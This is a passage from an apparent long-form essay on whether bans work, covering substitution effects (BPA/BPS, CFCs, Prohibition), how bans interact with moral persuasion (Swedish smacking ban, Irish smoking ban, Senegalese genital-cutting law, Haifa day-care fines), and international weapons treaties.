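Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed laboratory comparisons of the two chemicals and warned of "regrettable substitutions". On average, BPS was 0.32 times as potent as BPA in mimicking oestrogen, but results ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. If harm were proportional to this potency, and each kind of paper contained a similar amount of developer, the average figure would give

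101 − 0.32 × 83 = 74

so the switch would have avoided almost three quarters of the harm from the BPA paper it replaced. Even at 0.90 it would have avoided about a quarter. But potency in a dish is a poor measure of harm to people. Two of the studies in the review found that BPS was at least as potent as natural oestrogen in a different set of cell pathways, and BPS also affected reproduction in fish. The safest conclusion is that the restriction probably did some good but much less than it could have done.

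Switzerland banned BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* (Demierre, Reinhard and colleagues, 2024) found, over three rounds of sampling, that the share of samples containing BPA fell from 82% in 2013–14 to 11% in 2021. By then 60% contained Pergafast 201, a developer that the researchers consider less toxic. But the share containing BPS had risen from 3% to 19% even though it was illegal, so the ban reduced the shift to BPS but did not prevent it.

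European regulators have since moved towards restricting bisphenols as a group. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data* describes a German proposal to do this for environmental reasons. The European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025) sets out a ban on BPA and other hazardous bisphenols in materials that touch food. Its transition period mostly ended in July 2026, according to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *EU ban on bisphenol A in food contact materials* (2026). Banning a whole family of chemicals removes the easiest substitutes but risks banning some harmless ones before anyone has tested them.

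### When substitution is the aim

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) while companies developed replacements. CFCs were useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but they damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The treaty was meant to move industry to other chemicals so that people could keep using products such as refrigerators.

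One early replacement, HCFC-22, does about 5% as much damage to ozone per kilogram as the main CFCs. If people had replaced every kilogram of CFCs with a kilogram of HCFC-22, the displacement share would have been 100%, but the ban would still have avoided about 95% of the ozone damage. Many later replacements, called HFCs, don't damage ozone but do warm the climate, though generally less per kilogram than the CFCs they replaced. As demand for air conditioning grew, governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

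Several features of the treaty and the industry limited other kinds of displacement. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and producing them required a chemical plant. The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so a company could gain little by moving to one. Richer members paid many of the costs of switching in poorer ones, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

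Some hidden use of CFCs continued despite the ban. Smugglers brought them into the United States in the 1990s, when owners of older cars still needed them for air conditioning. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature*, based on air samples, that emissions of one CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public.

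The Montreal Protocol succeeded in phasing out CFCs without convincing people that refrigeration was wrong. Some consumers had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, which helped prepare the way for the treaty. Once safe alternatives were available, most people could obey the ban without noticing it. A government needs to change far fewer minds when it can offer a good substitute than when it asks people to go without.

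### Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of alcoholic drinks. The Volstead Act, which enforced it, covered almost any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol. Neither banned drinking itself. People could drink at home what they had bought before the ban, doctors could prescribe whisky, and churches and synagogues could use wine. Households could also make cider and fruit juice, which often fermented. Factories could make industrial alcohol, which bootleggers stole and tried to purify.

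Drinkers could therefore use most of the routes described above. Demand was strong, illegal producers needed little equipment, and Canada and the Caribbean could supply what Americans did not make. Customers broke no federal law by buying a drink, so they had little reason to report the seller.

#### How much people drank

Official records of alcohol consumption stop in 1920 because illegal sellers paid no alcohol taxes. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) instead inferred consumption from the effects of heavy drinking, including deaths from liver cirrhosis and alcoholism, mental illness, and arrests for drunkenness. They related these to recorded consumption in years when alcohol was legal, then used that relationship to estimate consumption during Prohibition.

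Miron and Zwiebel (1991) estimated that alcohol consumption in the United States fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70% over the next several years. If legal sales had fallen almost to zero, illegal supply would have replaced about 30% of earlier consumption at first and 60 to 70% later. Illegal supply seems to have taken several years to develop.

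Each indicator is an imperfect measure of drinking. Cirrhosis deaths can fall soon after consumption does, because a damaged liver may partly recover when someone stops drinking. But heavier drinking takes years to cause new cases, so cirrhosis figures could miss part of a later rise in drinking. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strictly the police enforce the law, and bootleg alcohol could kill people who drank no more than before. Using several indicators helps because their errors may differ.

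Prohibition may also not have caused all of the fall in cirrhosis deaths. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that these deaths had begun to fall before 1920, perhaps because of earlier federal measures against alcohol. State bans seemed to have made little difference, and the paper estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only about 10 to 20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on consumption and may even have increased it.

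Miron suggested three explanations. Drinkers might not respond much to price, though many studies suggest they do. The ban might have made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden, a form of backlash. Or the price might not have risen much, because black-market sellers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. He found some support for the last explanation.

Alcohol consumption just after repeal in 1933 was about the same as in the last years of Prohibition, and it took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. This could mean that the ban was no longer restraining drinking much by the end, but people were also poor during the Depression, and some habits may have changed. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) points out that repeal also did not lift restrictions evenly across the country. The years just after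 1933 are therefore an imperfect guide to how much Americans would have drunk in the 1920s without a ban.

#### From beer to spirits

*Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that illegal production soon moved from beer to spirits. It cites price increases of more than 700% for beer and 270% for spirits, based on data collected by the economist Irving Fisher, who supported Prohibition. The price of beer relative to spirits therefore more than doubled, as one would expect if sellers found bulky drinks harder to hide. These increases are hard to reconcile with Miron's suggestion that prices rose little, although illegal prices varied greatly and nobody recorded them systematically.

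Cato argues that Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban. Even if they did, total alcohol consumption could have fallen, because they drank much less beer. The more serious concern is that the same amount of alcohol became more dangerous. If illegal alcohol replaced 60% of legal consumption, Prohibition reduced harm only when illegal alcohol was less than about 1.7 times as harmful per drink as legal alcohol had been. At 70%, the limit was about 1.4 times. Some illegal alcohol contained poisons that the government required manufacturers to add to industrial alcohol to stop people drinking it. The harm from illegal alcohol also includes violence between bootleggers, which legal brewers had not caused.

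#### What communities learned

Prohibition had enough support in 1919 to amend the Constitution, but the country repealed the amendment 14 years later. Americans may have come to see drinking as acceptable. The economist Camilo García-Jimeno offers another explanation in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (2016).

In his model, people differ in their moral views of alcohol and in how much crime they expect Prohibition to cause. Each city chooses how strictly to enforce the law, and its residents revise their expectations after seeing what happens to crime. A voter who still disapproves of drinking may then support weaker enforcement because she has learnt that strict enforcement causes more crime than she expected. Weaker enforcement lets the alcohol market recover, which also makes the ban less useful.

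García-Jimeno fitted the model to data from American cities on policing, crime and votes on alcohol laws. He estimated that enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by about 15%, and that the alcohol market recovered to about 60% of its former size as cities relaxed enforcement. The 60% figure is close to the lower end of Miron and Zwiebel's range.

If he is right, support for a ban can collapse even though the norm behind it survives. A ban can also last without people coming to believe in it, which matters for governments. But no national opinion polls from the period show directly what people thought of drinking. The model separates moral views from beliefs about crime by assuming that people learn in a particular way, and some of the change attributed to learning could have been a change in values.

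### How to recognise full displacement

Displacement was incomplete in all the cases with usable figures. The table gives the break-even ratio for each.

| Ban | Substitute | Displacement share | How many times as harmful the substitute must be to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier bags, California | Bin liners, by weight of plastic | 30% | 3.3 |
| Alcohol, early 1920s | Illegal alcohol | About 30% | 3.3 |
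| Alcohol, later 1920s | Illegal alcohol | 60 to 70% | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| BPA in EU thermal paper | BPS paper | 82% | 1.2 |

A ban can displace much of the use it targets and still have a large net benefit, especially if the substitute is safer. The bisphenol restriction displaced more use than Prohibition did, but it was less likely to do harm overall because BPS, the substitute, appears to be weaker than BPA, while bootleg alcohol was often worse than legal alcohol.

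To find out whether displacement is complete, researchers need to track combined use of the banned product and its likely substitutes, and compare it with the total in a place that has no ban. If use of the banned product falls by 100 units but the total doesn't fall, all of that use has moved to the substitutes. Researchers also need sales figures from just across the border, since a smoker who buys cigarettes in the next state appears to have quit if they count only in-state sales.

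When people hide their use, physical traces are more reliable than surveys or company reports. Chemists can measure drugs in sewage, bisphenols in urine and CFCs in the air. A black-market price that settles near the old legal price suggests that illegal suppliers have easily replaced the legal ones. Injuries, deaths or litter can show whether the harm has fallen, but if it hasn't, people may have switched to something equally bad or kept using the banned product.

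Researchers who measure use soon after a ban may mistake temporary stockpiling for a lasting shift, or miss suppliers who need time to set up, as bootleggers apparently did.

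## Whether a ban replaces moral argument

A ban on smoking in pubs or on smacking children requires people to give up something they enjoy or believe is right, whereas the phase-out of CFCs did not. Such a ban appeals partly because its supporters hope the law itself will change these people's minds.

A ban could replace moral argument for one purpose but not for others. People use moral argument to win enough support to pass a law and later to keep it, and to persuade others to obey it when nobody is watching. Moral argument also gives people reasons they can apply to cases the law doesn't cover, such as whether to smoke in a car with a child when the ban applies only to workplaces.

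### Aristotle, Devlin and Hart

Aristotle thought law could do much that argument could not. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building, and that lawmakers make citizens good by training their habits. He thought argument works only on people whose habits have prepared them for it. He also thought adults need laws as much as children do, because most people respond more to punishment than to any sense of what is noble.

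Aristotle thought people act justly in the full sense only if they know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and do it from a settled character. A smoker who leaves the pub to avoid a fine falls short of this standard, although doing it every week may bring him closer. Aristotle also saw that laws are general and lawmakers can't foresee every case, so somebody must sometimes decide what the lawmaker would have said about the case at hand. He called the ability to do this well equity.

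The English judge Patrick Devlin gave law a more conservative role. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Britain stop punishing men for having sex with each other in private, because private morality was not the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, later part of *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965), that a shared morality holds a society together, and that society may protect it by law just as it protects itself against treason. He proposed identifying that morality by asking what twelve randomly chosen jurors would agree on after discussion. Devlin therefore assumed that agreement comes before the law, so his argument supports banning what nearly everyone already condemns but gives little support to a ban intended to change people's minds.

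The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Hart saw no evidence that private departures from conventional morality make societies fall apart, and pointed out that a society's morality can change without the society collapsing. He also thought that obedience from fear alone had little moral worth, and could not see what was gained by frightening people out of acts that harmed nobody.

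Hart's point about fear is a weaker objection to bans on harmful things. A barman breathes less smoke when customers smoke outside, whether they do it out of consideration or fear of a fine. But fear of a fine doesn't protect a child whose parents smoke at home, where inspectors don't check. Motives therefore matter for practical reasons too when a ban is hard to police.

In *Expressive law and social norms*, Nadler repeats the claim she made with Bilz that a law needs less policing if it changes what people think is right. This resembles Aristotle's view, but it leaves open how much argument it took to change people's minds, or how much it will take to persuade their children. A country that no longer needs inspectors to enforce a ban could still need teachers to explain why the ban is right.

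### Winning enough agreement

Sweden is the usual example of a ban that changed public opinion. In *Findings of International Research on Law Reform*, Durrant reports that 53% of Swedes approved of physical punishment in 1965, 26% in 1981, 11% in 1995 and 8% in 2011. The ban came in 1979, but support had started falling well before then. Other polls put it at 42% in 1968 and 35% in 1971.

Roberts gathered all the published polls he could find and concluded that the ban had no effect on attitudes. Support had begun to fall years earlier, and the ban did not speed up the decline. He thought changing opinion might instead have produced the law.

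The main polls give some support to Roberts, but the answer depends on how one measures the decline.

| Period | Support for physical punishment | Fall per year, in percentage points | Share of remaining supporters lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 to 1971 | 53% to 35% | 3.0 | 6.7% |
| 1971 to 1981 | 35% to 26% | 0.9 | 2.9% |
| 1981 to 1995 | 26% to 11% | 1.1 | 6.0% |

In percentage points, support fell fastest well before the ban. But as a share of the remaining supporters, it fell about twice as fast after 1981 as in the decade before. A defender of the ban could argue that it helped persuade the most resistant people. However, a different organisation ran the later survey and asked a slightly different question. The earlier polls asked whether physical punishment was sometimes necessary, and some people might agree with that without supporting it.

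An earlier reform is unlikely to have changed many Swedes' attitudes. In 1966, Parliament removed parents' last explicit permission to hit their children, just as support for hitting them was falling fastest. But in 1971, 60% of Swedes still didn't know that the law no longer protected parents who hit their children.

Swedes argued about corporal punishment throughout the 1970s. In 1975 a court acquitted a father who had left his three-year-old daughter covered in bruises, ruling that he had not exceeded his right to discipline her. Two years later 60,000 people visited an exhibition on child abuse in Stockholm, and many signed a petition for a stricter law. Parliament then banned corporal punishment by 259 votes to 6.

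The Swedish government kept making the case for the ban after the vote. The ban carried no penalties of its own, and Durrant notes that its aims included finding children at risk sooner and giving their families more support. The government sent every household with a young child a 16-page pamphlet that explained the reasons for the law and suggested other ways to discipline children. For two months it also printed information about the law on milk cartons. By 1981, 99% of Swedes knew about the ban.

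Any change in attitudes after 1979 could therefore have come from the law, the campaign or the existing trend. Bilz and Nadler doubt that information campaigns often change moral attitudes. If they are right, the law would account for more of any change. Leviner, in *The Swedish Prohibition against Corporal Punishment from a Comparative Perspective*, calls the ban a political success because Swedish attitudes and behaviour are now what the lawmakers wanted, but considers it only one of several causes. More than a third of UN members have banned all corporal punishment, but according to *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023), only a few of them have research comparing attitudes or behaviour before and after the ban.

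Ireland's smoking ban provides better evidence, because researchers interviewed the same people before and after it and did the same in a country without a ban. Ireland banned smoking in enclosed workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, on 29 March 2004. Health groups had campaigned for years, and the government had announced the plan more than a year in advance. By December 2003, 84% of the population knew that the ban was coming and that it was meant to protect health and safety.

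Most of the public supported Ireland's smoking ban before it began. Howell reports in *Smoke-free bars in Ireland* that 67% of the public and nearly 40% of smokers supported it then, and that 82% of the public supported it some months later. The two polls described the law differently, so the 15-point rise is only a rough measure of how much support grew.

In *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places*, Fong, Hyland and colleagues interviewed 769 smokers in Ireland and 416 in the United Kingdom a few months before the Irish ban and again eight or nine months after it. One of the team, Howell, was a public health doctor who welcomed the ban. Among the Irish smokers, support for a complete ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs, from 45% to 77% for restaurants and from 43% to 67% for workplaces. Support rose more in Ireland than in the UK for all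 seven kinds of place compared. When smokers were asked directly about the pub ban, support was even higher in Ireland, at 64%, compared with 25% in the UK. A general shift in opinion can't easily explain such a difference, so the ban, or the debate about it, probably changed many smokers' minds.

One reason may be that the ban turned out better than its opponents had predicted. Publicans had warned that enforcing it would put their staff at risk. But in the first six months, inspectors made 26,627 visits and found 94% compliance, and the authorities prosecuted only 11 of about 7,000 bars. Most respondents to a government survey said that pubs had become more pleasant.

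Another explanation from psychology is that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they are already doing. Nadler points out that this usually happens only when people feel they have chosen the behaviour. A smoker in an Irish pub had little choice, so experience of smoke-free pubs probably mattered more.

The change may also last. In France, the share of smokers who wanted smoke-free workplaces rose from 42% before a similar law to 54% a year after it and 69% after five years, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*. Non-smokers' support rose too, from 53% to 73%. Some of this rise might have occurred without the law, since smoking was already becoming less acceptable. Still, smokers have the strongest reason to oppose a ban, and one that many of them support is unlikely to be repealed as Prohibition was.

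A government can also pass a ban without first persuading the people it most affects. Many African governments did this when they banned female genital cutting, the removal of part or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Boyle and Preves, in *National Politics as International Process*, found that these governments were often responding to international pressure and meant the laws to change local attitudes rather than reflect them.

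Senegal passed such a law in 1999, a month before the United States published a human rights report that influences American aid. The member of parliament who introduced the bill said that nobody would really go to jail. The authorities made two arrests in the first year but dropped the charges after a public outcry. The government then spent two years explaining the law to the public. Pressure for the law also came from within Senegal, where activists had campaigned against the practice for decades. Only about 28% of the country's women had undergone it, so the law may have imposed a majority's view on a minority.

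Someone has to win the agreement needed to pass a ban beforehand, although a government may need to persuade only its own supporters, or foreign donors. Once in force, a ban can build some of the agreement needed to keep it, if living with it turns out to be easier than people feared. Ireland is fairly good evidence of this, but the Swedish polls can't show whether the ban added anything to a change that had already begun.

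### Obeying when nobody is watching

Parking tickets in New York provide a simple test of who obeys a law without being forced to. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations did not have to pay parking fines. Nadler describes research by the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel, who found that diplomats from countries with very corrupt governments were the most likely to accumulate unpaid tickets, apparently because they had brought their attitudes to the law with them. In late 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and violations fell by almost 98%. A credible penalty made nearly everyone obey the rule, whatever their attitude to the law.

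A ban that people find unjust may also make them less willing to obey other rules. Nadler and Elizabeth Mullen asked supporters of abortion rights to read about a legal outcome that either upheld or violated their convictions, and lent each a pen. Those who read about the violation were more likely to steal the pen. The theft was trivial and the effect may be brief, but it suggests that obedience depends partly on whether people respect the law in general.

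Genital cutting is much harder to police than parking because it happens inside families. Researchers in Senegal began studying villages near the Gambian border in 2004 and surveyed 265 women and 82 of their husbands. The law against cutting frightened people even though those interviewed knew of no case where anyone had enforced it. About 80% of respondents agreed that someone who openly broke it should worry about punishment. Most didn't know the details, which made them more afraid because they imagined the law covered more than it did.

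The survey asked women from families that traditionally practised cutting both what they did and what they wanted.

| Women from families with the tradition | Number |
|---|---|
| Continue the practice and support it | 50 |
| Continue it but have doubts or want to stop | 8 |
| Have stopped but still support it | 42 |
| Have stopped and are glad to | 27 |
| None of these | 10 |

Of the 69 women who had stopped, 42 (61%) would have preferred to continue. Hart would have seen little moral worth in their obedience, but their daughters were spared. Their compliance may be fragile, since they have no reason of their own to keep complying if the pressure disappears. Some of that pressure came from relatives and neighbours, so the law doesn't explain all 42 cases. Other neighbours put pressure on women to continue cutting by insulting uncut women and excluding them from ceremonies. One mother who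 had obeyed the law lost sleep worrying about what would become of her two daughters.

Other families continued the practice in secret. They gave up the public celebrations, and some cut girls as infants because neighbours were less likely to notice an infant recovering. National data suggest that this happened more widely. *Interventions to Stop Female Genital Cutting and the Evolution of the Custom* found that girls born in a region and year in which the authorities had enforced the law were cut almost a year younger.

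People who had given up the practice were much more likely than those who still supported it to believe in the law's power. They might have stopped because they feared the law, or they might have emphasised its power as an excuse for a decision their neighbours disliked.

The villagers' accounts suggest that the law worked best alongside persuasion. Since 1997 an organisation called Tostan had run education programmes in Senegal that often ended with whole villages publicly declaring that they would abandon cutting. One woman recalled that people in her village kept cutting after the law passed and stopped only after the campaign, which she thought had made the law stronger. The law gave opponents of cutting another argument in villages that were already divided, but it hardened resistance among supporters of cutting who saw it as an attack by other ethnic groups on their culture.

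Burkina Faso's experience is more favourable to bans. *The Impact of Legislation on the Hazard of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Crisman, Dykstra and colleagues, 2016) used household surveys to estimate girls' risk of being cut in each year, and found a sudden, substantial drop in 1996, when the country banned the practice. Attitudes usually change gradually, so a sudden drop in the year of the law is stronger evidence that the ban had an effect than a steady decline would be. However, publicity that accompanied the law could have contributed to the drop, and a ban gives families a reason to conceal cutting from interviewers. Burkina Faso's law also punishes people who know about a cutting and don't report it, which may have made secrecy harder than in Senegal.

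### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties might also weaken people's motives for behaving well when no one is watching. Economists call this crowding out, and their best-known example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pick-ups at ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child who had not been picked up. In week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (just under $3) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine in week 17 without explanation.

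| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last month of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness more than doubled under the fine and hardly fell in the month after it ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), introducing an attempt to repeat the study, summarise the usual explanation, which is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. On this account, removing the fine didn't bring the guilt back because parents still saw her time that way.

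Gneezy and Rustichini explain the increase in lateness without assuming that the fine made parents feel less guilty. The parents' contract gave the closing time but not the consequences of missing it, so parents might have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child. They learnt from the fine that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels. Lateness rose over several weeks, as one would expect if parents were testing whether anything worse would follow. They would still remember this after the fine ended, so the persistence of lateness is consistent with both explanations.

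Which explanation is right matters for bans. If the parents had just learnt that the consequences of arriving late were mild, a heavier penalty would have solved the problem. But if the fine had removed their sense of obligation, a heavier penalty might have made them punctual only while the centres charged it.

A defender of bans can reply that the fine resembled a price from the start. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely arrived more than half an hour late, so 10 shekels was roughly the going rate for the extra care. A ban can convey that an act is wrong even if the offender is willing to pay. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) draws this distinction, defining a price as what someone pays to do something permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing something forbidden. The experiments on legal limits support the reply, since people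 judged lawbreakers more harshly even when the breach was tiny. But a small, routine fine for breaking a ban may come to look like a price too.

Penalties can also strengthen moral motives. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found both effects, although crowding out was more common. One of their real-world examples is Ireland's tax on plastic carrier bags, introduced in 2002 after a publicity campaign about litter. The tax was small, yet bag use fell by about 94% within weeks. Bowles and Polania-Reyes suggest that the Irish saw the tax as a message about protecting the countryside, whereas the Haifa parents received no moral message. The comparison is imperfect because bringing a bag to the shop is easier than leaving work early.

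A closer comparison is a French city that also began to fine parents who collected their children late from its day-care centres. After a year, late pick-ups had fallen, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. It also charged more for longer delays and higher incomes, and could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the city gave parents both a moral reason to be on time and a clear idea of what would happen if they kept arriving late.

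A ban can therefore make people obey without agreeing, as many of the Senegalese women did, so long as they think somebody might find out if they disobey. When nobody is likely to find out, a government needs people to believe in the rule, and a penalty without a convincing reason may encourage them to hide what they do or treat the penalty as a fee. The most successful examples combined a rule with an explanation, so they can't show how much the rule would have achieved alone.

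### Cases the law does not name

The Irish study also provides a test of whether people apply the reason for a ban to places it doesn't cover, because Fong and colleagues asked about homes and cars as well as pubs. Smoke harms a child in a car just as it harms a barman in a pub, so a smoker who accepted this reason for the ban might stop smoking in both places.

| Smokers reporting that smoking happens there | Ireland, before and after the ban | UK, over the same period |
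|---|---|---|
| Pubs, on the last visit | 98% to 5% | 98% to 97% |
| Smoker's own home | 85% to 80% | 82% to 76% |
| Cars, with non-smokers present | 42% to 45% (not significant) | 38% to 30% |

Smoking at home fell by about as much in the UK, which had no ban, as in Ireland, and smoking in cars fell only in the UK. Irish smokers did not respond to the ban by smoking more at home. Many of them had come to support smoke-free pubs, but the ban had no visible extra effect on smoking in places it did not cover.

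Eight or nine months may have been too short for the idea to spread. The government had also presented the ban mainly as protection for workers, which may have limited the idea's reach, because a family car has no workers to protect. American drivers similarly condemn holding a phone but see little danger in a hands-free call. People seem to learn the rule more easily than the principle behind it, especially if nobody states the principle in general terms.

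A family from a Senegalese village had a daughter cut in The Gambia, where the practice was legal. Senegal's law did not apply to cutting abroad, but the villagers had taken part in the Tostan programme and agreed to give up the practice. The village's enforcement committee fined the family for breaking that agreement. It also threatened to report them to the authorities, wrongly believing that the law covered the case. The villagers had already decided in their agreement that cutting was wrong, and the law made the committee's threat more frightening.

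The best counterexample is the press's condemnation of the Iowa dentist, who had broken no law. If Bilz and Nadler are right that sexual harassment law shaped this reaction, people can learn a principle from a ban and apply it to conduct the ban doesn't cover. But courts, employers and campaigners had spent three decades arguing about what counted as harassment and why it was wrong. The law gave them an occasion and a vocabulary for that argument, but did not make it unnecessary.

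Lawmakers can also write a ban in general terms, so that it covers acts they haven't thought of. Sweden's law forbids hitting children and "other injurious or humiliating treatment", which includes ridiculing a child or locking one up. Such wording gives people a principle as well as a rule, but parents and courts still have to judge for themselves what is humiliating, a task Aristotle assigned to equity.

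A successful ban may make people worse at moral argument. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never hear a belief challenged come to hold it as "dead dogma" and lose sight of its meaning. Leviner asks whether something similar has happened in Sweden. People there take the ban on smacking so much for granted that they may have stopped discussing violence against children, although reports to the police and social services keep rising. In her comparison, child protection workers in Australia, where parents may still legally smack, seemed to talk about violence more directly than Swedish workers did. The rise in reports could simply mean that Swedes have become less tolerant of violence and more willing to report it. But Swedish social workers also prioritize cooperating with parents, and Leviner thinks this can keep violence out of sight even where almost everyone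 condemns it.

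## Weapons bans between states

A government can send inspectors to check that pubs obey a smoking ban, but no court or police force can reliably make governments obey a treaty that bans a weapon. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the governments involved have accepted its authority, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself or its allies.

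Governments are also fewer and more secretive than smokers. One government with a hidden stock of smallpox could undo the benefits of every other government's compliance, whereas one Irish pub that ignores a smoking ban does little damage. Weapons programmes are secret, and an insider who reports one risks prison or worse. Governments mostly watch a few rivals, while a teenager deciding whether to quit Instagram may count how many of her peers have left.

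Rivalry can also support a ban, because a rival may reply with the same weapon. Roughly, a government will refrain from using a banned weapon if

military gain < expected cost of retaliation + other costs of breaking the ban

A treaty works mainly through the political and legal consequences of breaking it. A violation can damage a government's reputation with allies and aid donors. The treaty can also give opposition parties and journalists at home a standard to hold ministers to, and some treaties require members to make violations a crime under their own law. A treaty can also make a weapon less useful militarily, because officers who don't expect to use it stop training with it and companies stop making it. In 1996, a year before any treaty banned landmines, the American electronics firm Motorola said it would try to keep its components out of them.

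When an army doesn't use a weapon, it is hard to tell why. The army may hold back because the weapon wouldn't help, because the enemy has it too, or because using it would be a disgrace. The most informative cases are those where at least one of these explanations doesn't apply.

### Chemical weapons

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price asks why gas became unacceptable when submarines and flamethrowers, which also horrified people at first, became ordinary weapons. He doubts that cruelty alone explains the difference, since high explosive is cruel too. Part of his answer is an accident of timing. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Nobody had a useful shell of this kind, so they seemed to be giving up little. But the promise marked gas as a separate category of weapon, linked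 to an old contempt for poison, and anyone who later used gas needed an excuse. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, it could argue that the gas came from cylinders, not shells.

Price thinks the promoters of gas also helped to stigmatise it. After the First World War, American chemical companies and army officers who wanted tariffs and funding warned that aircraft would soon be able to poison whole cities. Many people believed the warnings and concluded that gas should be banned.

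The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or possession. Many governments reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. Italy, a party to the protocol, gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither victim could retaliate in kind. Iraq, also a party, gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s and faced little more than criticism. These cases suggest that fear of retaliation was a large part of the reason when states did not use gas.

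The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, and created a body of inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared.

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. After the United States threatened to bomb, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but chemical attacks continued. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend counted 336 chemical attacks in the war, attributed about 98% of them to the government, and found that around 90% came after Ghouta.

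Most of those attacks used chlorine, which countries may legally own because they need it to disinfect water. Syria had switched from a nerve agent that inspectors could remove to a chemical that they could not. Chlorine usually kills far fewer people per attack than sarin, so disarmament may still have saved lives. However, the government kept or made some sarin and killed more than 80 people with it at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Conventional bombs and bullets killed far more civilians than either chemical.

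The Syrian government always denied responsibility for chemical attacks, which suggests it knew how strongly other states disapproved of them. But it was fighting for survival against opponents who couldn't retaliate with the same weapons, and it could tolerate the disapproval.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and possession of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. Compliance would have been hard to check anyway, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

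The Soviet Union was one of three governments that acted as official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Much of the work took place in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learnt the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

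Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) reports that some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Each side was wrong about the other. Inspections might have corrected both mistakes, but the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections, and some of its officials might have wanted the weapons anyway.

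The treaty may have made being caught more politically damaging, which would explain the lie about the meat, but it did not stop the programme. The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war with the West, but the two sides never fought one, and both had nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from this about the strength of the norm.

### A taboo without a ban

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even though governments did not adopt a treaty banning them altogether until 2017 and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but does not forbid the five recognised nuclear powers to use them.

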